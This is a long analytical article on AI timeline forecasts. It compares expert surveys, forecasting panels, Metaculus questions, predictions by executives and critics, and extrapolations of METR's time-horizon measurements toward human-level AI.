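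The organisers made a third estimate of the date by asking each respondent how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it, then extending that pace in a straight line. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. This is much closer to the HLMI answer than to the occupations answer, but it only weakly supports the HLMI answer, because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything. The straight-line estimate may also be too late, since 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first half.

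Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the 2023 date by 69 years, several times more than the HLMI date changed between any two rounds. This makes 2047 and 2042 poor estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. The direction of change is better evidence because the surveys used the same wording each time. From 2022 to 2024, researchers' dates moved earlier by 18 years for tasks and 66 years for occupations.

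### From three answers to one date

No respondent is asked for a single year, so the organisers have to calculate one. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a gamma distribution, which starts at zero on the day of the survey and has a long tail into the future. If t is the number of years from the survey, the probability that HLMI arrives around t is proportional to

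t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. Adding this up from zero to t gives F(t), the person's probability that HLMI arrives within t years. With two adjustable numbers and three points, the curve usually comes close to the answers without matching them exactly.

The organisers then average the curves of all n respondents:

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

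The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. If one respondent thinks HLMI is 90% likely within 20 years and another thinks it is 10% likely, their average at 20 years is 50%. A combined date of 2047 can therefore reflect either general agreement on 2047 or a split between people who expect HLMI very soon and people who expect it in a century.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps involve judgement. Analysts have to choose a type of curve, which matters most for years far from the three points, and a way to combine the curves. They also have to decide how to treat answers of "never". For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues entered 100 million years for these answers and found that the exact number made no difference. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Seven of their 170 respondents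 thought the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%, and 28 thought it would never reach 90%.

The combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Individual respondents' forecasts vary far more widely. The statistical uncertainty around the average shrank between 2022 and 2023, but only because the sample was larger. The researchers' opinions had not converged. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else, while citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference.

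### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Both sets of surveys also asked how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. Müller and Bostrom asked people to suppose that human-level AI exists and give the probability of superintelligence within 2 and 30 years. They defined superintelligence as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that supplied some of the respondents, published the answers by group. AI Impacts asked about AI "vastly better" than humans at all professions, and about a dramatic worldwide speed-up in technological progress, over the same two periods.

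| Median probability | Within 2 years of human-level AI | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence: all respondents, 2012–13 | 10% | 75% |
| Superintelligence: AGI conference only | 15% | 90% |
| Superintelligence: most-cited authors only | 5% | 50% |
| AI vastly better than humans: AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |
| Dramatic speed-up in technology: AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | 20% | 80% |

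The typical researcher in these surveys thinks a takeoff of under two years is possible but unlikely, and that superintelligence will probably follow human-level AI within a generation. In the 2012–13 survey, the mean probability for a takeoff of under two years was 19%, almost twice the median, because a minority gave high probabilities. People at the AGI conference expected human-level AI sooner, and a faster takeoff, than the most-cited authors did.

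The arrival of ChatGPT moved the expected date of HLMI by more than a decade, but it hardly changed how fast the median researcher expected AI to improve afterwards. The 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey gave the same medians as the 2022 and 2023 rounds, except that the 30-year figure for vastly better AI was 50% instead of 60%.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely it was that a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance" (41% to 60%). In each round, more than half of the respondents gave the argument at least an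 "about even chance", but no more than half called it "likely" or "quite likely".

A median of about 50% for the argument can be consistent with a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years, because the argument is only that feedback *could* make progress ten times faster within five years. A researcher can accept that and still think that shortages of chips, slow experiments or regulation will probably prevent it. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

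All these questions cover only the period after human-level AI arrives. If AI takes over AI research years earlier, much of the acceleration could happen before that period begins, so a forecaster who expects a very fast takeoff might still give a low probability of a big change in the two years after HLMI.

Forecasts of when machines could do the job of an AI researcher are more relevant to self-improvement. Between 2022 and 2023, the average wait for a 50% chance of this fell by about 22 years, with a wide confidence interval of 9 to 35 years, again leaving out extreme answers. Respondents skipped this question more often than any other in the survey, although 90% still answered it.

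AI Impacts also asked what had driven progress over the previous decade. Respondents thought AI would have progressed less if the price of computing had fallen more slowly than if there had been half as many researchers, half the funding, half the work on training data or half the progress in algorithms. If they are right, replacing human researchers with AI would increase research labour more than it would speed up progress. But an unusual number of people answered 0% or 100%, which the organisers thought meant that some had misunderstood the question.

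### What the public expects

Pollsters ask the public about the effects of AI more often than about when it will match human ability. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 17% of US adults and 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found less enthusiasm in both groups, with 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners favourable about AI's long-term impact. These answers are weak evidence of when people expect superintelligence, because someone who expects it next year may be more worried about AI than someone who thinks it will never come.

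The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, does ask about timing in its nationally representative Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults. In the 2023 wave, the median respondent expected sentient AI, meaning AI with its own feelings and experiences, within five years. One in five thought it already existed, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues. The five-year figure can't be compared with the researchers' 2047, because a machine could have feelings without being able to do every job, and vice versa.

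Walsh made a fairer comparison in 2017 by asking experts and non-experts the same question about human-level AI. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts. The non-experts were readers of a news website, so they did not represent the public. Still, their median was more than twenty years earlier than either expert group's, which fits the idea that people who work on a technology are more aware of its difficulties.

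The public does not expect AI to reach every milestone sooner than experts do. In a 2026 survey described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the public's median date for AI that reliably completes eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts' median. Programming is a narrow skill, and experts follow AI's recent progress in it more closely than most people do. The public may therefore underestimate both what current systems can do and how much remains before machines can do everything, though surveys with different samples and questions can't establish that.

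### How far to trust the researchers

The response rate of the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, and researchers with strong views about AI could be more willing to take part. To reduce this risk in 2023, the organisers described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The $50 payment also gave people without strong views a reason to answer. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI might arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

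Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not answered. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and highly cited authors were also underrepresented. Most such characteristics had no clear connection with the date people predicted for HLMI. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and since researchers educated there expect HLMI sooner, fuller participation would probably have made the combined date slightly earlier. This comparison cannot show whether people who ignored the invitation hold different views from similar people who accepted it.

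The invitation list is a bigger problem, because it consists of people who publish at academic conferences, where the leading AI companies publish less and less. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think researchers at those companies are probably underrepresented. Such researchers may have different expectations. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers are worth listening to because they see unreleased systems, but they also chose to work for firms trying to build AGI, and many stand to profit from it. A milder form of this bias affects the whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*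 (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

Even a perfect sample would consist of experts in AI, not in forecasting. Specialists have often forecast poorly in their own fields, and the AI Impacts answers show signs of the same weakness. In the new rounds, researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in the 2016 survey, but an earlier date for machines that can do every task. It is odd to expect machines to do every task sooner if most individual tasks will take longer than researchers had thought.

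Averaging many survey answers cancels out individual mistakes when some people guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons. It does not remove a mistake that everyone shares, such as a reaction to the wording of a question, and a larger sample only measures that mistake more precisely. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers take the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades seriously and disagree widely about it, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular year.

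Survey results also go out of date quickly. The researchers who gave the date of 2042 answered in December 2024, 21 months before the results appeared. The date had moved by five years in the 14 months before December 2024, so a survey today could well give an even earlier one.

A small recent poll is at least consistent with that. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, which puts the median between 2029 and 2031. 26% thought AI could already help build better versions of itself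 that continue the process with little human involvement, and another 21% expected this within two years. Only 6% thought superintelligence already existed.

With 103 respondents, each of these percentages could be off by eight points or more even if the sample were random. The definition of AGI also leaves out physical work and cost, so the poll does not show that researchers have moved their HLMI date from 2042 to 2030. The respondents, who publish on AI, disagree widely about how close current AI is to AGI. Almost a quarter believe that AGI has arrived, while just over half think that reaching it will take a fundamental breakthrough.

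## Forecasting panels, prediction sites and individual predictions

Like surveys, forecasting panels and prediction sites collect dates for human-level AI, but they also ask questions that will be settled within months or a few years, such as how well AI will score on a particular test by December. Once those questions are settled, the organisers can work out who forecast well, whereas nobody can check a survey answer such as 2042 until that year.

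A common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Someone who gave 80% to an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On 64 questions about AI, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, averaged 0.207, slightly better than always answering 50%.

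People who do well on such questions for years are called superforecasters. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Their record comes mainly from short-range questions about politics and economics, whereas AGI may be decades away.

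### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence was imminent. The experts also disagreed a great deal. About half the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

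In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost, but it still requires far more than doing most office work about as well as an average employee.

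The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median arrival year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Headlines tend to quote 2050 alone, which leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including it gives

P(AGI by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

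The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. For the overall probability of AGI to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%, halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% closer to 2057 than to 2050.

This is only an approximation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other. Suppose three experts give AGI a 30%, 80% and 100% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives probabilities of 15%, 16% and 90% for 2050, with a median of 16%. Calculating the panel's true median requires the individual answers.

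Under the question's unusual resolution rule, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. A forecaster who expects AI to meet the definition in 2040, but expects the panel to take another five years to reach that majority, should therefore answer 2045.

An earlier question had a worse problem of this kind. It asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a given scenario best matched reality, and FRI at first reported the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that a predicted share of panellists is different from a scenario's probability. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance might reasonably answer 0%, because she thinks the most likely outcome is that no panellist will choose that scenario. FRI changed the wording of its report. The AGI question avoids this mistake because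 it asks for the probability of a majority vote.

The panel's most recent wave, from June and July 2026, asked about economic growth but did not ask for a new AGI date. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The same expert gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. An economy growing by 10% a year doubles in about seven years, which is still slower than the four-year doubling that Christiano calls a slow takeoff.

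### Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The question on the "first general AI system" requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the betting site Manifold. The system must also do well on exams in many subjects and on programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions.

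In October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the median forecast was 2028 in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and 2040 in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The first median had moved up to October 2026 by December 2024, and the second to April 2030 by February 2025. Both have since moved later.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
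|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | October 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| April 2026 | April 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Metaculus forecasts put weakly general AI 22 months away in December 2024, about 22 months away in July 2025, and two years away in April 2026. For the harder question, the forecast wait grew from about five years in February 2025 to six and a half years in March 2026.

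A forecast date can keep receding without the forecast having been wrong. Someone who gives AI the same 3% chance each month of meeting the criteria will have a median about 23 months away until AI meets them. The criteria may also play a part, because AI companies have little commercial reason to build one system that passes all these tests. The questions could therefore stay open after AI has become more capable than the question writers had in mind. Opinion also varies widely around the median. In February 2025, the middle half of the forecast for the first general AI system ran from 2026 to 2038.

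### Executives and critics

The people most often quoted on AI timelines rarely give a full probability distribution, and each of them is predicting something slightly different.

| Person | What they predicted | Date given | Year of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks | Possibly 2026, perhaps much later | 2024 |
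| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence | Possibly within "a few thousand days" | 2024 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | AI more intelligent than people | 5 to 20 years | 2023 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026 or 2027 | 2026 |
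| Yann LeCun, neural network pioneer | Human-level AI | Several years, if not a decade | 2024 |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI | AI that can do any economically valuable task | About ten years | 2025 |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | AI that can do at least eight of ten hard tasks | Not by the end of 2027 | 2024 |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | Marked slowdown in AI progress | From 2027 | 2026 |

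Amodei and Altman argue that models have improved fairly predictably as companies added computing power and data, and they see no reason for this to stop soon. Hinton once thought human-level AI was 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind partly because thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it, which brains cannot do.

LeCun thinks language models will never reach human level, because they learn too little from text about how the physical world works. Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents lack lasting memory and cannot learn on the job. When he worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, going from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much work as reaching 90%, and so did each further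 step. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs very large increases in computing power for each further gain, and that companies have already made the cheap increases.

The two camps disagree less about dates than about methods. In 2024 LeCun pointed out that Altman's "few thousand days" came to roughly six to nine years, about the same as his own estimate. But LeCun's estimate was for human-level AI, and Altman's was for superintelligence.

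Nearly everyone in the table has something to gain from being believed. AI companies need investors and staff, and early dates attract both. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg calls superintelligence "in sight" while his company spends billions of dollars building it. LeCun left Meta to found a company developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors believe language models are a dead end. Marcus has built much of his public career on criticising language models. Forecasts that go against the forecaster's interests deserve more attention. Ord has spent years warning about threats to human survival, and early dates would make that work look more urgent, yet he expects progress to slow. Hinton left Google before he began warning that the technology he helped create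 could be dangerous.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is an anonymous website that grades well-known predictions. By September 2026 it had graded five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were Hinton's suggestion in 2016 that hospitals stop training radiologists, Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which partly explains why so few came true.

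Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on FRI's panel, judges the executives less harshly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he finds that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. The two verdicts are compatible, because the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. A one-year delay matters little to someone planning over a decade.

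The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made one of the most detailed individual forecasts in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicts an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029. The explosion has not yet happened, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that AI had met his benchmark predictions by spring 2026, while AI revenue was well below his rough projection of about $100 billion a year.

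### Predictions from before 2012

People have confidently predicted human-level AI since the field began. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten people could make significant progress on it in one summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985, computers still could not reliably recognise a face.

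Famous failed predictions are a poor sample, because people remember them for being wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) therefore collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The dates varied widely, and the most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed.

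The part of that result comparing experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a mistake in constructing and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. A clue to the error was that their public dataset does not record who was an expert, as AI Impacts explains in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* People still cite the original finding as proof that expertise is useless in this field.

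AI Impacts also used the collection to test two popular jokes about AI forecasts. One is that AI is always twenty years away, which is close enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check. AI Impacts finds weak evidence that predictions cluster around twenty years, but little sign that a bias causes this. The other, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive shortly before their own death, just in time for them to benefit. If that were true, predictions would cluster near the end of each author's expected lifespan, and older authors would tend to give nearer dates. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably has no substantial effect on AI predictions.

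Counting published predictions also gives too much weight to people who like making them. In the early 1970s, most computer scientists surveyed by the AI researcher Donald Michie did not expect human-level AI within about forty years. A typical researcher of the period may have been much more cautious than Simon and other public optimists, who were badly wrong. Yet Armstrong and Sotala's dataset includes Michie's whole survey as a single prediction.

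Surveys of researchers have sometimes forecast nearer events well too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 AI Impacts survey's forecasts for 32 milestones with what had happened six years later and judged them, taken together, "just right".

### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test because experts and superforecasters made forecasts on the same questions. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions, worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. They finished a month before ChatGPT came out.

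For one question, superforecasters and experts predicted when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together, but the small group of AI experts ended up further apart.

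Nobody can score a forecast for 2060 yet, so for distant questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. This encourages careful thought, but it also penalises a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong.

Question wording mattered as much as it does in surveys. The median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about 42% by 2070. In a follow-up survey that defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or has an equally profound effect, the median superforecaster gave it only a 13% chance by 2070.

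Hadshar reports a plainer contradiction in the same follow-up. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would before 2100. The second probability cannot be lower than the first, because the period before 2100 includes all the years before 2070. The difference is small, but it shows that even careful forecasters do not have settled probabilities for such events.

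By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups had given to what then happened in AI, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
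| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate, weapons and disease, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did, so the forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts, but the evidence does not show that it beat that rule either.

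### Benchmarks that arrived early

An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes found that forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The pattern continued after 2022. In April 2026, panellists expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks that take people three to three and a half hours with 80% success, up from an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

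AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054, according to Todd. FRI's median expert was more optimistic in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Experts who gave lower probabilities often argued that such problems need deep new concepts, not just known techniques. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof, but by October AI had also solved many less famous open problems. Marcus had called this kind of progress "pure fantasy" when the former Google chief executive Eric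 Schmidt predicted it in July 2025.

Not all forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. At the end of 2024, 421 people, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, forecast scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual). The median was too low on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

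They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to earn $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. Forecasters can extrapolate from past benchmark scores, but they have less data on how society reacts to AI. Todd adds that most forecasters, including himself, had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

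### Why good short-range forecasts may not help with AGI

In Epoch AI's data, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast last year's benchmarks about equally well, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's AGI dates. The group with later dates did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. That result concerns risk, not AGI dates, but both depend on long-range judgements that short-range questions barely test.

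Disagreements about when AGI will arrive are often about how to interpret benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. A forecaster can expect rapid benchmark progress and still share Erdil's view if she thinks real jobs require much that benchmarks leave out, such as keeping a large project on track for months without clear feedback. In that case, a correct forecast of next year's score supports both views equally. Evidence that distinguishes between them has to come from work that resembles a real job, or from the economy.

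The underestimates give anyone who expected AGI late because of slow benchmark progress a reason to move their date earlier. How much earlier depends on what AGI requires beyond what the benchmarks test, and no forecasting question resolved so far measures that. Faster progress than forecast will also bring AGI forward if the remaining obstacles are the kind of problem AI has been solving, but if they lie in physical work, reliability or learning on the job, AI can reach every benchmark early and AGI can still come late.

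Better forecasters may not solve this. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to less conventional questions. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI developers can improve their forecasting systems by testing them on thousands of past events, but there are no past cases of AGI arriving.

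## Extrapolating the measured abilities of AI systems

Nobody knows what exam score would show that a model can match a working professional, so METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take humans. This length is called the model's time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Both measures have risen for years, and forecasters extend the trends to estimate when AI will match human ability.

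### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and worked out the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

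According to Todd's *The most important graph in AI right now*, the original set had about 100 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and general reasoning, plus some machine learning research problems and quick computer tasks. How long a task took humans was a good predictor of whether the models would succeed at it. METR thinks this is because AI agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step.

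METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task that takes people a time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b). With b = 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and with b = 0.5 it is a sixteenth.

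### The trend so far

METR revised its tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing flawed ones. The table gives the 50% horizon on both sets. The 80% figures for o3 and GPT-5 are for the original tasks.

| Model | Release | 50%, original tasks | 50%, revised tasks | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 3.5 min | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | – | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 25 min |
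| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 50 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 to 14 h | about 1 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5 on the original tasks, and *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the one for Opus 4.5. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives the revised figures for o3 and GPT-5. GPT-5's measured horizon grew by more than half when METR changed the tasks, although the model was the same.

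METR published a new set of tasks in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks in this set that take a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of three to four months for models released in 2024 and 2025. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for the same reason as Ord, that companies would run out of cheap increases in reinforcement learning. Faisal gives METR's November estimate as 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

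The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. METR had averaged only the successful human attempts and used estimates for tasks nobody completed. Counting the failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

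A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which makes progress in those years look faster than it was, but more recent doublings don't have this problem.

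### Extending the trend

Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, a horizon of one work-month (about 167 hours) is log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away, and a horizon of one work-year (2,000 hours) is about 7 doublings away.

| Target | Doublings from 16 h | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 h) | 3.4 | 14 months: mid-2027 | 24 months: spring 2028 |
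| Work-year (2,000 h) | 7.0 | 28 months: summer 2028 | 49 months: spring 2030 |

If horizons double every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon in September 2026, they will reach a month in spring 2027. Requiring a higher success rate pushes the date back. Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success is about three hours, so a work-month is 5.8 doublings away, which would take 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one.

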